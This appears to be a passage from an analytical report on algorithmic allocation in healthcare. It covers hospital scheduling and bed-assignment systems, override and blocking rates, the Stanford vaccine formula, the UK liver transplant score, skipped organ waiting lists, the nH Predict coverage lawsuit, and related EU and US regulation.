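The fall in scheduling time is large enough that better rules and automation probably explain most of it. But this is a before-and-after study at one hospital, and staff may have improved for other reasons. According to the methods section, an independent assistant measured the time from computer logs, but according to the list of limitations, the schedulers recorded it themselves.

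Liang and colleagues adjusted the matching result for the month of the year, but each month occurs in only one of the two periods, so no adjustment can separate the system's effect from the season's. For scheduling time, they report a test statistic of 8.32, but their averages, spreads and numbers of days give about 52. The corrected figure would make chance an even less likely explanation, but the error suggests that nobody checked the calculations closely.

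Specialty matching rose partly because the system follows the same rule that the study uses to count a match. The rise shows that the software applied the rule more consistently than people had, but not that patients did better. The study did not measure complications, cancellations, waiting times or overtime.

Still, the system saved about five hours a day without a model to train or monitor. A hospital that tests a learned recommender with fixed rules should therefore also test the rules alone. Otherwise it may credit the model with savings that come from replacing a manual process. The study of the simulated electricity problem also left out this test.

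The rules still left staff with two hours of work. They spent about 30 minutes checking assignments, 60 minutes adjusting complex cases and 30 minutes fitting in emergencies. The study does not report how many assignments they changed, and the number cannot be determined from the time spent. The hospital performed about 218 operations a day, so staff would have changed about 30 assignments (14%) if each adjustment took two minutes, or about 120 (55%) if each took 30 seconds.

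The 5.7% of operations without a matching nurse may include some overrides, where staff changed the assignment by hand, but they also include cases where no suitable nurse was available or the system used the general pool. Pay may also affect overrides, because specialty matching makes up 30% of each nurse's performance score. A scheduler who moves a nurse to an unfamiliar specialty for a good reason could therefore lower that nurse's score, which may discourage sensible changes.

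### How often rules block the model and staff override the system

A hospital needs to know two rates to judge a design that combines a model, rules and staff, and each is hard to interpret without the other. The *blocking rate* is the share of decisions in which the model's first choice breaks a rule. The *override rate* is the share in which staff replace the system's recommendation.

| | Staff rarely override | Staff often override |
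|---|---|---|
| **Rules rarely block** | The model may have learned the rules, or the rules may be too loose to matter | The model may be poor, or staff may know something that it does not |
| **Rules often block** | The rules change many decisions, and staff accept the results | The rules may exclude good options, or the model's next choices may be poor |

A low override rate can also mean that staff have stopped checking. The hospital can therefore use the table to decide where to look, but it still has to review individual cases.

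Counting rule blocks and staff overrides together helps show whether the rules are causing the overrides. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, the rules block the model's first choice in 100 of them, and staff override 60. If 40 of the overrides follow a block, staff reject 40% of the recommendations that the rules changed and about 2% of the rest. The hospital should then examine its rules and the model's second choices. If only 6 overrides follow a block, staff reject 6% of both groups, and the rules are probably not the cause.

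The hospital also needs to record what staff choose when they override a recommendation. In the five-bed example, a bed manager who replaces C with D stays within the permitted set, so the safety bound still holds. A manager who chooses A puts the patient in a shared room, which the rules forbid. If 30 of the 60 overrides were like the choice of A, 3% of placements would break a rule that the software treats as hard. The software would still report no breaches of its own, so a hospital that checked only its output would miss these.

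Neither Helm and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report these rates. In the Indiana pilot, a manager combined the recommendations with other knowledge, so the results reflect both the manager and the system. Without an override rate, another hospital cannot tell how much the results depend on having a good manager. The override rate could matter a great deal, since in Bertsimas and Pauphilet's replay of hospital records, most of the reduction in waiting time disappeared when only a fifth of the recommendations took effect.

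Liang and colleagues also cite results from commercial scheduling systems, including 220 extra operations a month at a health system in Tennessee. That figure comes from a company announcement. Even if it is accurate, it does not show whether the software, its rules or the staff's corrections produced the extra operations.

A shield can record the blocking rate as it works. If a filter removes forbidden options first, the hospital can still have the model score them, solely to record this rate. This works badly for a model trained with a mask because, as the Craftax results suggest, its first choice without the mask may be almost arbitrary. A high blocking rate would then be little evidence of how well the model ranks permitted beds.

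The Indiana system needs a different measure because its model only forecasts demand and doesn't recommend assignments that a rule could block. The hospital could solve each day's plan again without one of the rules, count how often the plan changes, and compare the expected understaffing in the two plans. For example, if the rule that keeps nurses within their pod changed one plan in ten and left two more shifts short each month, managers could decide whether shorter journeys justified the extra short shifts. The Ningxia system has no model, so only the override rate applies.

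Small pilots can measure these rates only roughly. The Indiana figures imply about 98 shifts by travelling nurses, at one avoided shortage for every four shifts. Even if staff had changed none of them, the true override rate could be as high as about 3%. A rate near zero is also weak evidence about rare patients, for whom both the model and the rules are most likely to be wrong.

The override rate does not show whether staff are right to override. Comparing outcomes after accepted and rejected recommendations would be misleading, because staff probably override more often for difficult patients. The photograph trial suggests a better method. When several permitted beds are safe, a hospital could randomly assign each shift either to follow the model's choice or to let staff choose among those beds. Staff could still stop a dangerous placement on any shift, and the hospital would count these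 interventions separately.

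## Failures of allocation rules and the legal response

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which staff should get the first Covid-19 vaccines. The formula put administrators and others who worked from home near the front. It selected only seven of about 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who were treating many of the Covid patients. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, point out that the formula involved no machine learning, since people wrote the instructions and a computer carried them out.

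The formula was as deterministic as any allocation rule in the earlier sections. It did not meet the first two conditions of the safety argument, which are that the rules cover the serious harms and that their inputs are correct.

### Why the Stanford formula left out the residents

Stanford's first batch of COVID-19 vaccine held 5,000 doses, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). The AI Incident Database entry *Frontline workers protest at Stanford after hospital distributed vaccine to administrators* explains that staff earned points for age, for their job and under state guidelines, up to a total of 3.48. Residents had no assigned location, such as a nursing unit, and said in an email that they therefore got zero points for location. They also got fewer points because they were young, according to Palo Alto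 Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020).

The missing location is an input error, but correcting it might not have prevented the failure, as some invented scores show.

| | Age | Exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager aged 68, working from home | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Resident aged 29, no unit recorded | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The same resident, unit recorded | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

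The manager gets 0.3 for a clinical job that normally involves patients, though he now does it by video. Even with the right unit on record, the resident comes second, because in the formula, age can make up for a lack of exposure.

California's health department had instead advised hospitals to consider the risk of exposure at work first, then age group, then other factors such as medical conditions (CDPH, 2020). This is a lexicographic order, like the one in the kidney exchange. It puts the resident first if the exposure data are right, but it also fails if the resident's unit is missing.

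A hospital can defend giving weight to age, since older people are much more likely to die of Covid. Ross and Brodwin suggest that Stanford's formula seems to have aimed to prevent deaths rather than infections. But the risk of dying from an infection caught at work is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance that it is fatal, and adding points does not calculate that product. Suppose a resident has a 10% chance of infection at work before more doses arrive, and the manager has a 0.1% chance. If infection kills 1 in 2,000 people of the resident's age and 1 in 50 of the manager's, the resident's risk of death is 0.005% and the manager's is 0.002%. The resident should then be vaccinated first, even if the only goal is to prevent deaths from infections at work.

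A trial run would probably have exposed the problem. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the hospital could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training, and then checked who would get a dose. Reviewers could have seen that seven residents out of 1,300 was wrong without knowing the correct order. Beam suggests that the developers may have skipped this step because they understood every factor in the formula and assumed it would produce the result they intended. A hospital that writes its own bed rules could easily make the same assumption.

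Residents contacted the vaccine task force, which allegedly left the list unchanged. About 100 residents and fellows then protested on 18 December, and a hospital manager there told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", as BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reported. The hospital apologised, dropped the formula and gave residents more doses. Residents and department chairs could have told the designers which doctors were in the Covid wards that month, but neither group had taken part in designing the process, one resident said in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*.

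### When a prediction decides who gets a liver

Britain's Transplant Benefit Score uses a statistical prediction, whereas Stanford used hand-written points. The prediction covers only five years, both on the waiting list and after a transplant, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating TBS estimates methods*.

The five-year limit affects young and old patients differently. Here are two invented patients, with their expected years of life:

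| | Aged 65 | Aged 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, no transplant | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Next five years, with transplant | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| **Benefit within five years** | **3.7** | **1.9** |
| Whole life, no transplant | 0.8 | 4 |
| Whole life, with transplant | 12 | 30 |
| **Benefit over a whole life** | **11.2** | **26** |

The older patient gains more over five years, but the younger one gains more over a lifetime. Most people who get a new liver survive most of the next five years, so survival with a transplant (the second row) hardly differs between patients over that period. The ranking then depends mainly on survival without a transplant (the first row), and a score meant to measure benefit comes close to measuring how soon someone will die without a new liver.

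Seven patient groups made this objection in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accept that fewer people have died on the list under the scheme, but argue that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. They also quote research from *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which found that some older patients who were not ill enough to join the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very severe disease.

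BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. The difference later grew to 156 days. Some of this difference follows from the scheme's purpose, since patients who can survive longer can wait longer. But the liver surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that younger patients deteriorate on the list, which reduces their chances of a successful transplant, and that some die before receiving one.

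NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, replied that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those in most need. There is a good argument for this, because the score compares a transplant now with no transplant, but a patient who misses one liver may get the next. If the 35-year-old can safely wait three months and the 65-year-old cannot, giving the first liver to the older patient may save both. The argument weakens if the younger patient keeps losing livers to new arrivals. The BBC interviewed a woman who had waited almost four years.

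The president of the British Transplantation Society added that any change that favours one group will disadvantage another. That is true while livers are scarce, but it does not show that the current allocation is right.

Figures on deaths only partly support the official reply. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults on the ordinary list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Under the scheme, the yearly figure ranged from 6% to 12%, with some years clearly better than before and at least one no better. The pandemic also disrupted transplants during this period, so comparing years cannot isolate the score's effect.

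### Patients with liver cancer

The score uses separate models for patients with and without cancer but puts both groups in one ranking, so an error in one model moves a whole group. If the cancer model overestimated survival on the waiting list by six months, every cancer patient would lose six months of predicted benefit and fall behind patients without cancer who needed a liver less, while the order among the cancer patients would still look sensible.

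By May 2020, the scheme's monitoring committee had concerns about offers to cancer patients. That month, *Updating parameter estimates* (Taylor, 2020) set out plans to re-estimate the models. Taylor notes that the designers had chosen the original factors for their clinical relevance alone, without testing whether each was statistically significant. The re-estimated models came into use in October 2022. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) used the problem to argue for more transparency in a *Lancet* article, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. In their statement of April 2025, the patient groups were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

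A fixed rule can also be slow to correct. In September 2025 a review committee circulated a draft recommending that a new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable and that patients should be able to appeal against their priority. PSC Support's *NLOS* responded on behalf of people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that usually begins before middle age and can destroy the liver. PSC Support objected that adjustments the service had agreed to more than five years earlier were still not in place. A hospital that freezes its rules for safety needs a faster way to change them.

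Software can depart from a correctly written allocation scheme. On 11 September 2019, during an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes, an untested change also entered the liver software and altered how many patients appeared on the list for an offer. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it eight days later. The proof that a system stays within the rules holds only if the program applying them is the one somebody checked, so each update to related software calls for another check of that program.

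The benefit score cannot serve every patient, so the scheme sets aside about a tenth of the relevant livers for people with *variant syndromes*, conditions such as unbearable itching that justify a transplant without making death likely. This guarantees a share to patients who would seldom be offered a liver on predicted survival. Although the score is deterministic, the scheme chooses these livers at random. In the first ninety months, 491 of 4,910 livers went to this pathway.

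### Organs that skip the list

In American organ allocation, people have bypassed rankings that the computer produced correctly. A local *organ procurement organisation*, the non-profit that recovers organs in its region, makes the offers and is normally supposed to follow the national matching system's ranking. When it skips patients, the system records an *allocation out of sequence*.

*Organ Transplant System 'in Chaos' as Waiting Lists Are Ignored* (The New York Times, 2025) found that organisations skipped patients for nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the share a few years earlier. Improving the ranking does not help patients whom the organisations never call.

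The organisations say they depart from the fixed order to save organs. A kidney deteriorates outside the body, and if forty hospitals decline it in turn, taking fifteen minutes each, ten hours pass. An organisation that expects this may go straight to a hospital that usually accepts such kidneys. The fixed procedure can therefore be too slow to serve as a fallback.

But the Times found that the share of organs thrown away had not fallen as the practice spread, though it should have if most of the skipping rescued organs. This finding isn't conclusive, because hospitals might have discarded even more without the practice, for instance if organisations were recovering more organs of doubtful quality. Still, it puts the burden on the organisations to show which organs they saved.

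In August 2024, the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, told it to draw up a plan to deal with the practice. A ban alone would probably waste some organs. Britain has a written fast-track procedure for livers that nobody on the ordinary list has taken. In its first ninety months, 2,006 livers went to the fast track and surgeons transplanted 777 of them. The procedure fixes in advance when the ordinary order stops applying, so the person offering the organ doesn't have to decide that at the time.

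The equivalent for a hospital bed-allocation system would be a written rule for urgent exceptions. It might let staff depart from the ranking once four wards have refused a patient or the patient has waited six hours. Exceptions outside that rule would then stand out in the records.

### A predicted length of stay

Medicare is the public health insurance for older Americans, and *Medicare Advantage* plans are private insurers' versions of it. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owned naviHealth. naviHealth's model, *nH Predict*, compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long the patient will need care, often in a nursing home, after leaving the hospital.

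In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, patients' families allege that the insurer used the prediction in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying while patients still needed care. They also allege that the model has an error rate of more than 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that are reversed, and that the insurer relied on only about 0.2% of patients appealing.

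UnitedHealth responds that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company says the tool helps staff and families plan what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The 90% figure is weak evidence of the overall error rate because it covers only denials that were appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, 200 (0.2%) are appealed and 180 of those (90%) are reversed. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. It is likely below 90%, since people presumably appeal more often when they have a strong case, but we can't tell how far below from the appeals alone.

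Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT, a medical news site, that managers had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the model predicted. For a single patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If staff worked under such a target, they may have followed predictions they disagreed with, so a low override rate would not be evidence that they agreed. A rule that only requires a human signature might not change much, because a person would still sign each decision under such a target.

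In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The judge let two contract claims go forward, which rest on plan documents that told members clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

### What Medicare requires

Since January 2024, a federal regulation (42 CFR 422.101) has required Medicare Advantage plans to apply Medicare's coverage criteria when deciding whether care is medically necessary. Plans must also consider the patient's own medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. They may write their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and they must publish those criteria with the supporting evidence.

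In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme, explained how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end care based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition. The agency added that a plan cannot use artificial intelligence to shift published criteria over time, because those criteria are static.

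Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to the design in the earlier sections. A plan has the option to stop paying only if the patient no longer meets a published criterion, whatever the model predicts. The plan can still pay for more care than the model suggests.

It still differs from a hard constraint in software. The criteria contain phrases such as "reasonable and necessary", which a program cannot check the way it can check whether a bed is in a single room. An insurer could build a partial check that blocks a denial until a clinician has recorded which criterion the patient fails and the note that supports that finding. The program could confirm that both fields are filled in, but an auditor would have to read a sample to find out whether they contain a reason. The requirement to consider the individual also limits how mechanical the rule can be, because two patients with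 the same diagnosis and the same predicted stay may be entitled to different decisions.

### European law

European law regulated organ allocation before it regulated AI. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* (Lebret, 2023) describes a protocol to the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention that requires countries to allocate organs by "transparent, objective and duly justified rules according to medical criteria". A fitted score could meet this standard if the public can see how it works and the reasons for it. The United Kingdom has not joined the convention, so the protocol does not bind the British liver scheme.

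The European Convention on Human Rights does bind it, and its ban on discrimination can cover a rule that is neutral on paper but puts one group at a disadvantage in practice, even if nobody intended that result. Lebret adds that the human rights court examines differences based on age less strictly than those based on sex or race, and that it gives governments more latitude when they distribute scarce resources. Both qualifications would matter to younger liver patients.

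The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses, which are now due to apply from 2 December 2027. The list clearly covers a model that ranks patients in an emergency department, but it may not cover one that picks beds for patients already admitted, unless that model also affects who receives care or counts as a regulated medical device, for which other dates apply.

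Developers must test a high-risk system, run a risk management process throughout its life, control the quality of its data, keep logs and explain its limits to users. A competent person must be able to understand the system, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The act also requires designers to take account of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

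None of this requires deterministic limits. Developers must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. A shield that blocks shared rooms for infectious patients would be a good way to do so, but a developer could argue for another method. Recital 73, part of the explanatory preamble, comes closest to a requirement. It calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate, but a recital helps courts interpret a law and creates no duty of its own.

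The right to override is probably compatible with a hard constraint. The act gives the person in charge power over the AI's recommendation but does not entitle them to ignore the hospital's infection rules. A hospital could therefore let staff reject bed C for bed D while its booking system still blocks bed A. If staff need an exception, the logs should record that a person made it.

The act's definition of AI leaves a gap. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the act would not cover a formula like Stanford's if a European hospital used it. General law on discrimination and patient safety would still apply, but a hospital that replaced a risky model with a bad formula would no longer have to meet the act's testing and logging duties.

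### Clinical decision support in the United States

American law asks first whether software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
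- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. Earlier guidance treated software that gives a single recommendation as likely to be a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That single option resembles a permitted set with one member, although the guidance doesn't require fixed rules to produce the set.

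Fixed rules make the fourth condition easier to meet. A nurse can review a reason such as "Beds A and E are shared rooms, and this patient needs isolation" in seconds. But the rules don't explain why the model ranked bed C above bed D, and a score of 0.71 for C doesn't give the nurse a basis to review, so a developer would also have to show the main reasons for the ranking.

Many allocation systems are never tested against these four conditions, because the same law separately excludes software for the administrative support of a health facility. Its examples include admissions and determining eligibility for health benefits. A bed-management program or an insurer's coverage tool may therefore escape device regulation altogether, even though its output can affect a patient as much as a diagnosis does. The Medicare rules fill part of this gap for coverage tools, but the hospital's own rules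 may be the main safeguard for bed allocation.

### What a reported failure can establish

Case reports are good evidence that something can go wrong. The Stanford case alone shows that a deterministic formula can be unsafe even when people wrote it and understand each factor.

The Stanford case provides almost no evidence of how often allocation formulas fail. Suppose 200 hospitals used a formula to allocate their first vaccines. The failure rate would be 0.5% if only Stanford's formula was bad and 20% if 39 others were as bad, but the news coverage would be the same if nobody noticed those 39.

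Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. Stanford's residents worked together, could compare who had received an offer, and knew how to organise a protest. A patient who waits two extra days for a monitored bed does not see the list of other patients and may never suspect that a rule caused the delay. Published cases therefore probably over-represent failures that affect large, well-connected groups and miss those that affect a few patients a year.

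The organ figures differ because the network records every offer, so the 20% has a known denominator. But the 20% includes all departures from the list, wrongful or not. Identifying the wrongful ones would require knowing the reason for each departure and the time left before the organ became unusable, and estimating whether the next patient's hospital would have accepted it.
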